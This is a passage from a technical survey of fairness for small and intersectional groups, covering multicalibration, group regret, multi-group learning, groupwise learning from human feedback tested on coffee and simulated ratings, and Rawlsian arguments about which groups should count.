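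The proof uses a population with roughly 1/ε types of people, whose true rates rise in small steps, and a small family of groups chosen so that a multicalibrated predictor has to be nearly right about every type. Estimating one rate to within ε takes about 1/ε² people, and there are about 1/ε rates to estimate, so the total is about 1/ε³ people. If the list of groups is fixed, the number of people needed grows only as 1/ε², because the designer can estimate each cell's average separately, but it also grows in proportion to the number of cells.

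Adding groups requires relatively few extra samples. In the bound from *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026), they contribute only a term on the order of ε⁻² log|𝒢|. However, *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026), which studies predictions made one at a time before each outcome is known, proves that three non-overlapping groups are enough to make multicalibration harder than calibration if group membership may depend on the prediction as well as on a person's features.

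These measures weaken the protection of tiny groups. A group's sum can't exceed its mass, so a group with a mass below ε passes however wrong its predictions are, much like the groups that Kearns and colleagues' definition exempts. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) warns of the same problem for individual slices. A limit that shrinks with the square root of group mass reduces the problem, and Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, cite a proof that this limit has no extra requirements. The table shows the average error that each kind of limit permits within a group when ε or α is 0.01 and all the group's members are at a single level.

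| Group's share of the population | Same limit for every group | Limit proportional to the square root of mass |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 1% | No limit | 0.10 |
| 0.01% | No limit | No limit |

### Why overlapping groups do not compete

If a person's features X determine which groups they belong to, then the true rate among people with those features, p(X), is right on average about every slice of every group, so it satisfies all the requirements at once. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) concludes that a predictor can be equally trustworthy for arbitrary subgroups without becoming less useful.

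Group maximin has no such common solution. In the earlier four-cell example, the policy that was better for the small cells was worse for the large ones. By contrast, making predictions more accurate for one cell does not require making them less accurate for another. Correcting the predictions for one group may temporarily worsen them for an overlapping group, but later corrections can fix that.

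Dividing the population further therefore requires more data rather than more sacrifice. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) notes that in the extreme case, where each person is a separate group, only p itself passes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that no small sample is enough to learn p in such detail, so they restrict the class to groups that an algorithm can identify efficiently.

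They also prove that multicalibration need not reduce accuracy much. For any set of predictors, some multicalibrated predictor has a mean squared distance from the true probabilities less than 6α above that of the best predictor in the set. Requiring equal error rates, by contrast, can conflict with accuracy. For example, Tay-Sachs disease is rare in general but much more common in the Ashkenazi Jewish population. Equalising error rates could mean giving Ashkenazi people predictions that are too low, whereas multicalibration requires accurate predictions within both populations.

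Improving predictions for one group can worsen them for another if the predictor lacks the features that distinguish the groups. Suppose two equally large groups look identical to a lender's model, but one repays 30 percent of its loans and the other 70 percent. The model has to give both the same predictions. If it predicts an average repayment rate of 50 percent, it is off by 20 percentage points for each group, and any change that helps one hurts the other. A lender barred from using race as an input can face this conflict.

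### Calculating the worst-off group's utility

Accurate predictions let a designer estimate a group's average utility under a policy without observing every member's outcome. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to an applicant who repays it and 0 to one who defaults, and a refusal is worth 0.4. The designer can assign each member who would get a loan their predicted probability of repayment, assign 0.4 to each member who would be refused, and average these values over the group.

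*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) proves that if a predictor's calibration errors within a group add up to at most α, then for any policy that selects people above a threshold, the average outcome calculated from the predictions is within α of the true average. The threshold may differ between groups.

Multiaccuracy would not be enough, because the policy sorts people by their predictions. In the earlier group with predictions of 0.2 and 0.8 and true rates of 0.4 and 0.6, a lender that approves everyone above 0.5 would calculate an average utility of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50. The predictions are correct on average across the group but too high for the half that gets loans.

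If every group's calculated average is within α of its true average, then the lowest calculated average is within α of the lowest true average. A designer who picks the policy with the highest calculated minimum therefore gives the worst-off group at most 2α less than the true maximin policy would, because the best policy may look up to α worse than it is and the chosen policy up to α better. The designer can also run the calculation on many records that lack outcomes, which avoids relying on ten observed outcomes per cell.

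When a cell has only ten people in the training data, its calculated average mostly reflects what the model learned from people outside the cell, as with shrinkage, and nobody can verify that it is within a small α of the true average. The data also have to show what happens under each option, but a lender seldom learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### What accurate predictions leave open

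Multicalibration does not guarantee anyone a minimum level of utility. If a cell's members average 0.30 under the current policy, a perfect predictor of utility predicts an average of 0.30 for them, but someone must still decide whether to change the policy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that members of a disadvantaged group may have lower salaries because of past discrimination, so accurate predictions of loan repayment may reproduce the disadvantage. They accept that preferential treatment may be appropriate in such cases.

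The available features also limit what the predictions can do. If the data record only each applicant's group, the best prediction for every member is the group's average, so qualified members of a group with low repayment rates receive low predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues add that outcomes may be much more uncertain in one group than in another, and that multicalibration could help identify this difference but not remedy it. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), a survey, notes that calibration alone does not separate informative predictors from uninformative ones, but that multicalibration over a rich class of groups does imply good performance on measures of loss.

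*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) raises a philosophical objection to the common assumption that a score calibrated within each group means the same thing for members of every group. It argues that calibration cannot guarantee this in the sense that matters for fairness. In the earlier lending example, for instance, a score of 0.6 was correct for women and for Black applicants, but Black women repaid only 40 percent of their loans. Multicalibration over the cells would correct that score, but the same problem could recur within each cell.

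### Tests of multicalibration on real data

*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models need these corrections in practice. The study used five tabular datasets on income, bank marketing, credit default, mortgages and medical visits, two text datasets and two image datasets. The models ranged from decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters. For each dataset, the study defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, including a few intersectional ones such as Black women, and measured the highest calibration error of any group.

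They compared uncorrected models with models corrected by the patching algorithm, by a newer family of algorithms based on two-player games, or by older methods that don't use group membership. One of the older methods, isotonic regression, fits a single rising curve that converts a model's scores into probabilities. The table shows the worst group's calibration error on the dataset of medical visits.

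| Model | Uncorrected | Patching | Game-based | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

Models that were already well calibrated gained little or nothing, while poorly calibrated ones improved a lot. This pattern held for most tabular datasets, but on the mortgage data even neural networks improved by 0.03 to 0.07. The results for patching are identical, probably because the best setting gave all the data to the patching algorithm and left none for training the original model, an option the researchers tested. If so, the column shows what patching achieves without a trained model to start from.

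Patching did better on text and images, where there was more data. It reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments. For a vision model that detects cancer in tissue images, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Isotonic regression also helped in four of the six experiments. For a language model that detects toxic comments, the worst group's error was 0.032 with isotonic regression and 0.043 with patching. Hansen and colleagues recommended trying methods like isotonic regression first, because patching needed a long search for good settings and sometimes reduced accuracy, by about 2 percent on the mortgage data.

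This was the most systematic evidence available in 2024, but we can infer little from it about thousands of small groups. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 on a dataset of about 11,000 people may also be noise.

Halevy and colleagues went further, with up to 81 groups at a time that combined race with disability. They used American census data to predict employment and income in ten states over four years, which gave 80 tasks. As many as 55 of the groups each made up no more than 0.25 percent of the population, and the smallest averaged about 30 people.

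Their main score averages two percentages, the gain in balanced accuracy and the reduction in the worst group's calibration error. With all the groups included, patching scored 8.3 for employment and 9.9 for income. Since balanced accuracy fell slightly, the worst group's error must have fallen by about 17 and 20 percent. Results improved further when the researchers first trained the model on artificial records made by blending pairs of real ones. When disabled people were the only group, however, patching increased the error by about 30 percent for employment. Patching was therefore more useful for many small groups than for one large one, but the smallest group had about 30 people, so the measured errors must be very noisy.

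### Multicalibration at Meta

Tax and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, argue that companies have rarely used multicalibration because engineers struggle to define protected groups and fear making their models worse. Their method, MCGrad, requires only a list of features. It trains a series of decision trees to correct the model's errors, with the model's current prediction as an additional feature. A tree can then isolate a slice of the data, such as "women over sixty with predictions below 0.3", even if nobody listed that group. MCGrad repeats this with the corrected predictions until the loss on held-out data stops improving.

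The researchers compared methods on 11 datasets using a measure from *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025). The version used here divides each group's calibration error by the amount expected by chance and takes the largest result. On a very large collection of automatically generated groups, MCGrad reduced this measure by 56 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for isotonic regression and 1 percent for the original patching algorithm. Its advantage was much smaller on fewer than 15 groups chosen in advance, where it reduced the measure by 54 percent, compared with 51 percent for a rival method that was given the groups.

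Tax and colleagues say their results contradict Hansen and colleagues' finding that isotonic regression is often competitive. Part of the disagreement may come from sample size, because the same calibration error gives a higher value on Tax and colleagues' measure in a larger sample, and some of their datasets have more than three million records. On the medical visits dataset, which both teams used, Tax and colleagues also found little to correct and improved the measure by only 2.8 percent.

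At Meta, MCGrad supplies more than a million predictions per second. It significantly outperformed an older calibration method on 24 of 27 models in live tests, and it reduced the loss for 88.7 percent of about 120 models in a separate comparison. These results show that multicalibration is practical at scale, but they cover all users together and so don't measure how much it helps the worst-off group. MCGrad's default settings also require at least 160 training records in each final branch of a tree. This limits overfitting, but no single tree can isolate a smaller group, so many intersectional cells will not get their own correction.

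### Groups known only through proxies

Often a designer cannot check predictions for a group because nobody recorded who belongs to it. Bharti and colleagues consider the case where another model guesses membership from other features. They prove that the calibration error on the true group g is limited by the error on the guessed group ĝ:

$$\mathrm{ECE}(f,g)\le\mathrm{ECE}(f,\hat g)+\min\Big(e,\ \sqrt{e\cdot\mathrm{MSE}(f)}\Big)$$

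Here ECE is the sum of calibration errors over all predicted levels, weighted by group mass as before; e is the share of the population whose membership the proxy gets wrong; and MSE is the predictor's mean squared error. The proof uses the fact that the two groups differ only in the people the proxy misclassifies. Each of those people can change the total by at most 1, and by less if the predictor is accurate.

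The designer can calculate the right-hand side and can lower it by patching the predictor on the guessed groups. Bharti and colleagues tried this on Californian census data and on 127,118 chest X-rays. The table shows the upper bound on any true group's calibration error when the predictor was a decision tree.

| Task | Missing information | Before patching | After patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
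| Public health insurance | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

These guarantees are useful for large groups but almost useless for small ones, because the measure weights each group's error by its share of the population. Any group that makes up at most 13 percent of the population automatically meets a limit of 0.13, even if every prediction for its members is wrong.

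The proxy's error rate can be misleading for the same reason. In the income task, the proxy for Black women was wrong about 2.7 percent of people. But if a group makes up 3 percent of the population, a proxy that classifies everyone as a non-member is wrong about only 3 percent of people. To judge a proxy for a small intersectional group, a designer would need to know what share of the group's members it identifies and what share of the people it selects belong to the group.

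## Judging each group against the best it could have

Accurate predictions can tell a designer what each group would get under a policy, but not how much is enough. One possible standard is the best that the group could have had. Group regret measures how far a policy falls short of it:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_g(\pi)=\max_{q\in\mathcal{H}}W_g(q)-W_g(\pi)$$

where 𝓗 is a stated set of policies, called the benchmark class. The designer can choose the policy whose highest group regret is as low as possible, or require every group's regret to stay below a small limit ε.

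### Regret compared with utility

Suppose one policy must serve three groups, and no available policy can help group 1.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Lowest utility | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Q | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| R | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

As in the earlier example of a group stuck at 0.30, all three policies tie under group maximin. If P raised group 1 to 0.31, maximin would pick P, even though group 3 would get 0.30 less than under Q. A regret rule subtracts each group's utility from the highest utility that group could get, which is 0.30 for group 1 and 0.80 for the other two. Group 1 has no regret under any policy, so the rule picks Q. It would still pick Q if group 1 got 0.31 under P, because group 1's regret under Q would be only 0.01.

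The objection to regret is that group 1 has zero regret but is still badly off, because its best option is poor. Minimising regret alone gives no reason to search for a better option. It can even favour a better-off group. Suppose policy X gives two groups 0.30 and 0.95, while policy Y gives them 0.40 and 0.80. The highest regret is 0.10 under X and 0.15 under Y, so the regret rule selects X and leaves the worse-off group at 0.30, while maximin selects Y, which gives that group 0.40.

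A tiny group can still determine the policy under a regret rule. In the earlier example, a cell with 0.1 percent of the population could gain 0.01 if everyone else lost 0.2. A regret rule would reject that trade, but would accept it if the cell gained 0.25 instead.

Agarwal and Zhang argue for using regret in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022). They describe two groups, one whose outcomes can be predicted perfectly and one whose outcomes are too noisy for any model to predict well. The model with the lowest worst-case loss concentrates on the noisy group, and its highest regret is 0.21, compared with 0.03 for another model. But they also construct a case where they call the model with the lowest worst-case loss "arguably the right choice".

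A regret rule also needs an estimate of the lowest loss each group could have. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) describes Agarwal and Zhang's method, which trains a separate model on each group and subtracts its loss from the group's loss under the shared model. If the separate model memorises a group of ten, the group's lowest possible loss appears to be 0, and its regret is overestimated.

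### When overlapping groups can all do well

The groups' interests conflict in these examples because everyone gets the same policy. In the earlier four-cell example, policy 1 gave 0.90 to the two large cells and 0.50 to the two small ones, while policy 2 gave everyone 0.70. If the designer can treat the cells differently, the large cells can get policy 1 and the small cells policy 2. The minimum is then 0.70, the same as under policy 2, and the population average is 0.86, higher than under either policy alone.

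This works for any number of overlapping groups, as long as every group is a union of cells. Let π give each cell c the policy in the benchmark class that is best for it, and write m for mass. Then for every group g,

$$W_g(\pi)=\sum_{c\subseteq g}\frac{m_c}{m_g}\max_{q}W_c(q)\ \ge\ \max_q\sum_{c\subseteq g}\frac{m_c}{m_g}W_c(q)=\max_qW_g(q)$$

No group has positive regret, because choosing the best policy for each part of a group is at least as good as choosing one policy for the whole group.

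The difficulty is learning what is best for each cell when many cells have only a few people. Multi-group learning sets a more modest goal. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, define it as finding one predictor f such that

$$L(f\mid g)\le\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}L(h\mid g)+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every } g\in\mathcal{G}$$

where L(f | g) is the average loss of f on group g. The predictor f can combine several rules from the benchmark class, but it competes only with the best single rule for each group.

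In utilities, this guarantee also says something about the worst-off group:

$$\min_gW_g(\pi)\ \ge\ \min_g\max_qW_g(q)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ \max_q\min_gW_g(q)-\varepsilon$$

The last expression is the highest worst-group utility that any single policy in the benchmark class can achieve, minus ε. A policy with low regret for every group therefore does almost as well for the worst-off group as the maximin choice from that class. A maximin policy that treats groups differently could still do better.

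Whether all groups can meet their benchmarks also depends on how loss is measured. *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (Blum and Lykouris, 2019) gives an example with two equally large groups, A and B, that share 20 percent of their members. Everyone only in A has a positive outcome, and everyone only in B has a negative one. Of the people who belong to both, half have a positive outcome, and nothing distinguishes them from the other half.

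Suppose each group wants a low average of its false positive and false negative rates. Only 10 percent of A's members have negative outcomes, and all of them are in the overlap with B. The best rule for A predicts "negative" for the whole overlap. It makes no false positives and misses a ninth of A's positives, so its average is 5.6 percent. The best rule for B predicts "positive" for the overlap and has the same average.

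Each person in the overlap can get only one prediction. If they get "positive" with probability p, A's false positive rate is p and B's false negative rate is 1 − p. At least one of these is 50 percent or more, so at least one group has an average error rate of 25 percent or more. The conflict arises because, for A, a false positive in the overlap counts nine times as much as a false negative, and the reverse is true for B. If we counted each group's errors instead, a mistake about a person in the overlap would count equally for both groups, and the conflict would disappear.

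Rothblum and Yona found that all groups can always meet their benchmarks if the best prediction for a person depends only on that person's features and chance of a positive outcome, not on the rest of the population. This result assumes that each person considered alone has a unique best prediction. Average error and calibration error both meet the condition, which is why multicalibration can satisfy overlapping groups.

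They also warn that a decision-maker who wants to discriminate could fill the benchmark class with rules that are bad for a particular group. The group's regret would then be low because even the best rule in the class would serve it badly. The choice of benchmark class therefore needs separate scrutiny.

### One specialist for each group

Blum and Lykouris consider people who arrive one at a time. For each group and each rule in that group's benchmark class, their method creates a specialist that applies the rule only to members of the group. When someone arrives, the algorithm picks one of the specialists for that person's groups at random, favouring those that have done well so far. It then updates the records of all the specialists for those groups, so one person's outcome provides information about every group they belong to.

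With N specialists, a group's average regret after T_g of its members have arrived is at most on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{T_g}}$$

Ten binary attributes give 59,048 proper conjunctions, and with ten rules for each there are about 590,000 specialists. Ignoring constants, the bound is 0.12 for a group with 1,000 members, but for a group with ten it is 1.15, which is uninformative.

Under this guarantee, a group that left and set up its own lender, using the best single rule it knew, would gain almost nothing once enough of its members had arrived. But the group might do much better with a combination of rules.

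Under a regret guarantee, adding finer groups can raise the standard for everyone. Blum and Lykouris give an example with a group S that makes up half the population. One rule is wrong about everyone in S and right about everyone else, while the other has a loss of 0.2 for everyone, which makes it the better single rule for the whole population. Using the second rule for S and the first for everyone else would reduce the population's loss to 0.1, but if the only groups are S and the whole population, a standard algorithm ends up with at least 0.15. Adding "everyone outside S" to the list of groups would solve the problem, because the algorithm would then have to match the first rule's zero loss on those people.

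If a lender sees outcomes only for the loans it makes, the algorithm has to make some loans to gather information, and Blum and Lykouris found no method that was best in every respect. One method learns separately for each pattern of group membership, but its bound grows exponentially with the number of groups. Another avoids this exponential growth, but its bound for a small group depends on the size of the whole population. For a group of 1,000 in a population of one million, that bound is ten times as high as with full feedback.

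Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, adapt the specialists to an ordinary training sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, every group's regret is at most ε if the sample size is at least on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\gamma}\ln\frac{|\mathcal{G}||\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. With 59,048 groups, 1,000 rules, ε and δ both at 0.05 and γ at 1 percent, this is about 840,000 people before constants. Squaring the number of groups raises it to about 1.3 million, but reducing γ to 0.1 percent raises it to 8.4 million.

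They also give a simpler method that produces a list of instructions:

1. Start with the rule that has the lowest loss for the whole population.
2. Look for a group g and a rule h such that h does better on g than the current list does, by more than a set tolerance.
3. Add "if the person is in g, use h" to the top of the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such pair remains.

Like the patching algorithm for multicalibration, this process ends because each addition lowers the overall loss. If every group has at least 1 percent of the population and the tolerance is 0.05, each addition lowers the loss by at least 0.0005, so there can be at most 600 additions if the loss starts at 0.30. But the simpler method needs more data, on the order of 1/(ε³γ²) instead of 1/(ε²γ). Tosh and Hsu do not know whether either method can run efficiently with a very large group class, since both seem to require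 checking every group or solving a hard search problem.

### Distortion and what comparisons reveal

These methods use directly observed losses, but a language model developer often knows only which of two responses a user preferred, not by how much. Suppose 60 percent of users get a utility of 0.6 from response A and 0.5 from response B, while the other 40 percent get 0 from A and 1 from B. Most users prefer A, but A's average utility is 0.36, while B's is 0.70.

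Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measure the resulting loss by distortion in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). Brodkey and colleagues apply the measure to each group k:

$$\mathrm{Dist}_k(\pi)=\frac{\max_{q}W_k(q)}{W_k(\pi)}$$

The numerator is what the group would get from its best fixed lottery. A fixed lottery chooses responses with the same probabilities for every member. In the example, always serving A has a distortion of 0.70 / 0.36, or 1.94. A distortion of 1 means the policy matches the benchmark. A policy that serves members differently can have a distortion below 1.

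Distortion is regret expressed as a ratio, so it gives more weight to losses in groups whose best achievable utility is low. A shortfall of 0.10 gives a distortion of 1.50 if the group's best is 0.30, but only 1.13 if its best is 0.90.

Brodkey and colleagues assume that a user with utilities U(a) and U(b) prefers a with probability σ(β(U(a) − U(b))), where σ is the logistic function and β measures how reliably users choose what they like better. With one comparison per user, the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee in the worst case is

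$$D(\beta)=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^\beta+1}{e^\beta-1}$$

This is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.07 for β = 4 and 5.00 for β = 10. It rises with β because more reliable choices reveal less about how strong a preference is. If users always choose what they like better, a slight preference and a strong one look the same.

Gölz and colleagues showed that Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves this bound for a whole population, given enough data. NLHF looks for a single lottery that no other lottery beats on average in users' comparisons. Its guarantee does not cover subgroups, whose members may dislike the responses that most people prefer.

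### Groupwise learning from human feedback

Brodkey and colleagues designed groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF) to extend the guarantee to every group on a list. A designer could run NLHF on each group if the groups did not overlap, but when they do, a user may belong to several and can get only one lottery. With K groups, running NLHF separately on every pattern of membership means solving up to 2^K problems, each with only a fraction of the data.

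GLHF instead has one specialist per group, with a lottery and a weight. All specialists start with equal weights and the same reference lottery, and no lottery may move more than a set distance, τ, from that reference. For each new user, the algorithm does the following:

1. It mixes the lotteries of the specialists for the user's groups, giving more influence to those with higher weights.
2. It draws one response from this mixture and another at random from the remaining responses, and asks the user to choose.
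3. It gives the winner a positive score and the loser a negative one, scaled so that the mixture's own average score is zero.
4. It shifts each of these specialists' lotteries towards the winner and away from the loser.
5. It raises a specialist's weight if the specialist's lottery had a positive average score, and lowers it if the score was negative.

Suppose the mixture serves response A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.1, and the user prefers A. A's score is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 and B's is −0.3 / 0.4 = −0.75. A specialist that serves A with probability 0.6 and never serves B has an average score of 0.15, so it gains weight. A specialist that serves A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.5 has an average score of −0.35, so it loses weight.

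The deployed policy is the average of all the mixtures the algorithm used while training on T users. A new user needs to provide their group memberships but no comparisons.

The proof treats the two kinds of update separately. The shifts in step 4 ensure that no fixed lottery does much better than a group's specialist in that group's comparisons, and the weights in step 5 ensure that the specialist does not do much better than the mixture. Together they limit how far any fixed lottery can beat the policy within group k. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance of winning a comparison minus the chance of losing it is at most

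$$\varepsilon_k=8\sqrt{\frac{RH}{Tp_k}}+\frac{8RH}{Tp_k}$$

for every group at once. Here p_k is the group's share of the population, so T p_k is the expected number of its members in the data, and R is the number of responses minus one. H is the sum of τ, a term that grows with the logarithm of K, and ln(2K/δ). The result for utility is then

$$W_k(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{\max_qW_k(q)}{D(\beta)}-\frac{2\varepsilon_k}{\beta}$$

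As with multi-group learning, the amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the smallest group's mass. The constants are large. With four responses, six groups, δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.5, reducing ε_k to 0.1 requires roughly 190,000 members of the group. With 59,048 groups, it requires nearly three times as many.

The guarantee is stronger for groups whose members agree. If every member has the same favourite response and the limit τ allows the policy to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1 as the amount of data grows, whatever β is. Intersectional groups may have more uniform preferences than broad ones, which would help them, but they also have fewer members to learn those preferences from.

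A guarantee for each group does not always protect the population as a whole. Brodkey and colleagues imagine three equally common types of user who all get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from response B. One group contains types 1 and 2, and the other contains types 2 and 3. A policy that gives A only to type 2 has a distortion of 2 in both groups but 3 in the population, because type 2 counts towards both group averages. Adding the whole population as one of the groups avoids the problem.

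### Coffee ratings and synthetic ratings

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on data from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and treated them as utilities. Of the 3,744 people who rated all four coffees, they set aside 375 to help choose the groups and used the other 3,369 for the study. The groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little or moderate coffee expertise, people with children, and people who mainly worked from home.

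The algorithm learned from one simulated comparison per person, in which the coffee with the higher rating won. The researchers measured utility with the ratings of people outside the training data. They limited how far each lottery could be from uniform, so it could give a favourite coffee a probability of at most about 73 percent if the other three were equally likely.

In the second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" as each of sixteen personas, which differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. The researchers combined the ratings into artificial respondents and used 1,497 of them. The table shows the highest distortion of any group, averaged over many runs.

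| Ratings | GLHF | NLHF | GLHF without subgroups | Untrained uniform lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| Synthetic | 1.07 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.74 |

GLHF without subgroups did only slightly better than NLHF, so most of the improvement came from using group membership. The improvement did not reduce utility for the population as a whole. In the coffee study, the distortion for the whole population was 0.992 with GLHF and 1.005 with NLHF.

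The coffee result is less impressive when compared with the uniform lottery, which serves each coffee a quarter of the time and involves no learning. The lottery's highest distortion was 1.12, so about four-fifths of GLHF's advantage over NLHF came from avoiding the harm that NLHF did to some groups. In the synthetic study, the uniform lottery did much worse, partly because two of the six answers were false and it gave them a third of the time.

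The theory does not explain these results. Users in the main tests always chose the option with the higher rating, which corresponds to an infinite β and makes D(β) infinite too. In further tests with β = 4, GLHF had a highest distortion of 1.09 for coffee and 1.06 for the synthetic ratings, compared with 1.27 and 1.32 for NLHF. But the coffee study was too small for the error bound to be informative. For people aged 45 or over, ε_k is about 2.5, although a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1.

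Neither study measured results for an intersectional group. Each study defined its groups by a single attribute, such as "women" or "people aged 45 or over", so women over 45 could have fared badly without the results showing it. Each study also had only six groups, which gives little evidence about lists of hundreds or thousands. Even for these broad groups, the measured worst case is noisy, because each test of the coffee policy included only about 48 people aged 45 or over.

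The researchers chose some groups because their preferences differed from the population's, which favours a method that can treat them differently. They also explored the coffee data before settling on the groups, and they describe both studies as exploratory. The synthetic ratings came from one language model simulating different readers, so they don't measure what those readers want. The studies also did not compare GLHF with other methods that use group membership, such as MaxMin-RLHF.

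### When one policy must serve everyone

GLHF works because it can give different people different responses. It needs each user's group memberships during training and in use, and someone has to name the groups in advance. A language model may have this information in a user's settings or saved memory. A lender might not be allowed to use it, and a public notice has to be the same for everyone.

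Without separate treatment, the groups compete again. In the earlier example of two equally common groups with opposite preferences, serving each user according to their group leaves no regret. If everyone instead gets the first response with probability q, the groups' regrets are 1 − q and q, so the highest regret is at least 0.5. Adding groups to the list can then raise the lowest achievable value of the highest regret but never reduce it, whereas with separate treatment, adding groups mainly requires more data.

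The balance also depends on which groups are common in the data. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) simulated groups that needed different models. When one kind of group became more common in the data, the highest regret of a single model fitted to everyone's data rose substantially.

The coffee study had a similar result. When Brodkey and colleagues let the lotteries move further from uniform, NLHF's single lottery improved for the population as a whole but got worse for women, people aged 45 or over and people with less coffee expertise. GLHF's highest distortion fell from 1.11 to 1.07 over the same range.

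Treating groups separately does not remove the conflict when resources are scarce. A language model's response to one user leaves its responses to others unchanged, but if a lender has money for only 100 loans, each loan to a member of one group leaves one fewer for everyone else. Each group's best outcome on its own might use up the whole budget, and then no policy could bring every group close to its benchmark.

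## Which groups should count, and how small they may be

When groups compete for one policy or one budget, the list of groups helps determine who gets priority. Splitting groups more finely can lower the minimum that group maximin maximises but never raise it, which leaves open how fine the groups should be. The list could contain a few broad social positions, every individual, the combinations of legally protected attributes, or any group an algorithm can find in the data.

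### A few social positions

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) judges a society from only a few "relevant social positions". Farmers, for example, divide into dairy farmers, wheat farmers and so on indefinitely, and nobody could assess so many competing claims. Most people hold two relevant positions, that of an equal citizen and a place in the distribution of income and wealth. Rawls chooses these because his theory concerns society's main institutions, which favour some people from birth. He assumes that people generally enter other positions voluntarily.

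For Rawls, sex or race defines a further position if a society uses it to assign unequal basic rights. If men have greater rights, for example, he accepts the inequality only if it benefits women and is acceptable from their standpoint. He thinks such inequalities seldom, if ever, benefit the less favoured, so the short list of positions should usually be enough in a just society.

Rawls also gives broad positions priority over narrower ones. Workers in one industry may lose from free trade, but he would still allow it if it were desirable for equal citizens or the least advantaged. He sees no way to protect every interest at all times once positions become more specific.

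The main objection to a short list of groups is that existing societies are not just, and the list can miss combinations of disadvantage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, the philosopher Charles Mills argued that principles for a nearly just society cannot assess a racist one. Even if sex and race both count, comparing men with women and Black people with white people separately can hide how Black women are treated, as it did in the case against General Motors. Rawls's reasoning would allow a position defined by both race and sex if institutions gave Black women fewer basic rights than others, but a model can perform badly for them without changing anyone's rights.

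Rawls does combine other kinds of disadvantage. His rough definition of the least advantaged covers people with poor family origins, fewer natural endowments and worse luck in life. However, he assumes everyone's physical needs and mental capacities are within the normal range, which sets aside many disabled people.

To identify the least advantaged in practice, Rawls suggests counting everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median. Both methods select people by how well off they are, so they are closer to protecting the worst-off share of the population than to applying maximin over combinations of attributes.

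Defining the least advantaged as everyone with less than half the median income can mislead a designer who tries to raise the group's average. Suppose five people have incomes of 10, 18, 40, 60 and 80. Half the median is 20, so the group contains the first two people and its average is 14. If a policy raises the second person's income to 22, only the first person remains in the group and its average falls to 10, although nobody is poorer. Using a fixed share of the population avoids this, since the average of the poorest two rises from 14 to 16.

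Rawls's reasons for a short list of groups apply only partly to AI systems. Computers can compare thousands of groups, though data on each remain scarce, and people rarely choose their race, sex or disability. Rawls also distinguished the justice of institutions from the problem of dividing a fixed stock of goods among people with known needs. A lender with a fixed budget faces something closer to the problem of dividing goods, so applying the difference principle to lending goes beyond his argument.

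### Individuals instead of groups

If each person's welfare is what matters, groups are only a means of measuring it, and a group average can measure it poorly because it ignores differences within the group. Suppose the worst-off cell contains two people. Policy X gives them utilities of 0.10 and 0.70, policy Y gives them 0.35 and 0.41, and everyone else gets 0.80 under both. The cell averages 0.40 under X and 0.38 under Y, so group maximin selects X, although Y gives the worse-off person more than three times as much utility.

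Leximin over individuals selects Y. So does a typical version of prioritarianism, the view that "benefitting people matters more the worse off these people are" (a definition Himmelreich and colleagues quote). If we give this priority by adding up the square roots of people's utilities, the pair scores 1.15 under X and 1.23 under Y.

The two views disagree when one person is very hard to help. Suppose someone at 0.05 could reach 0.06 if everyone else fell from 0.80 to 0.40. Leximin requires this sacrifice however many people make it. The square-root rule rejects it even if there is only one other person, because that person's loss counts about 12 times as much as the gain. The same rule would also let the worst-off person fall from 0.05 to 0 if this raised 41 other people from 0.80 to 0.81. A rule that gave more priority to the worst-off would require more than 41 people to gain.

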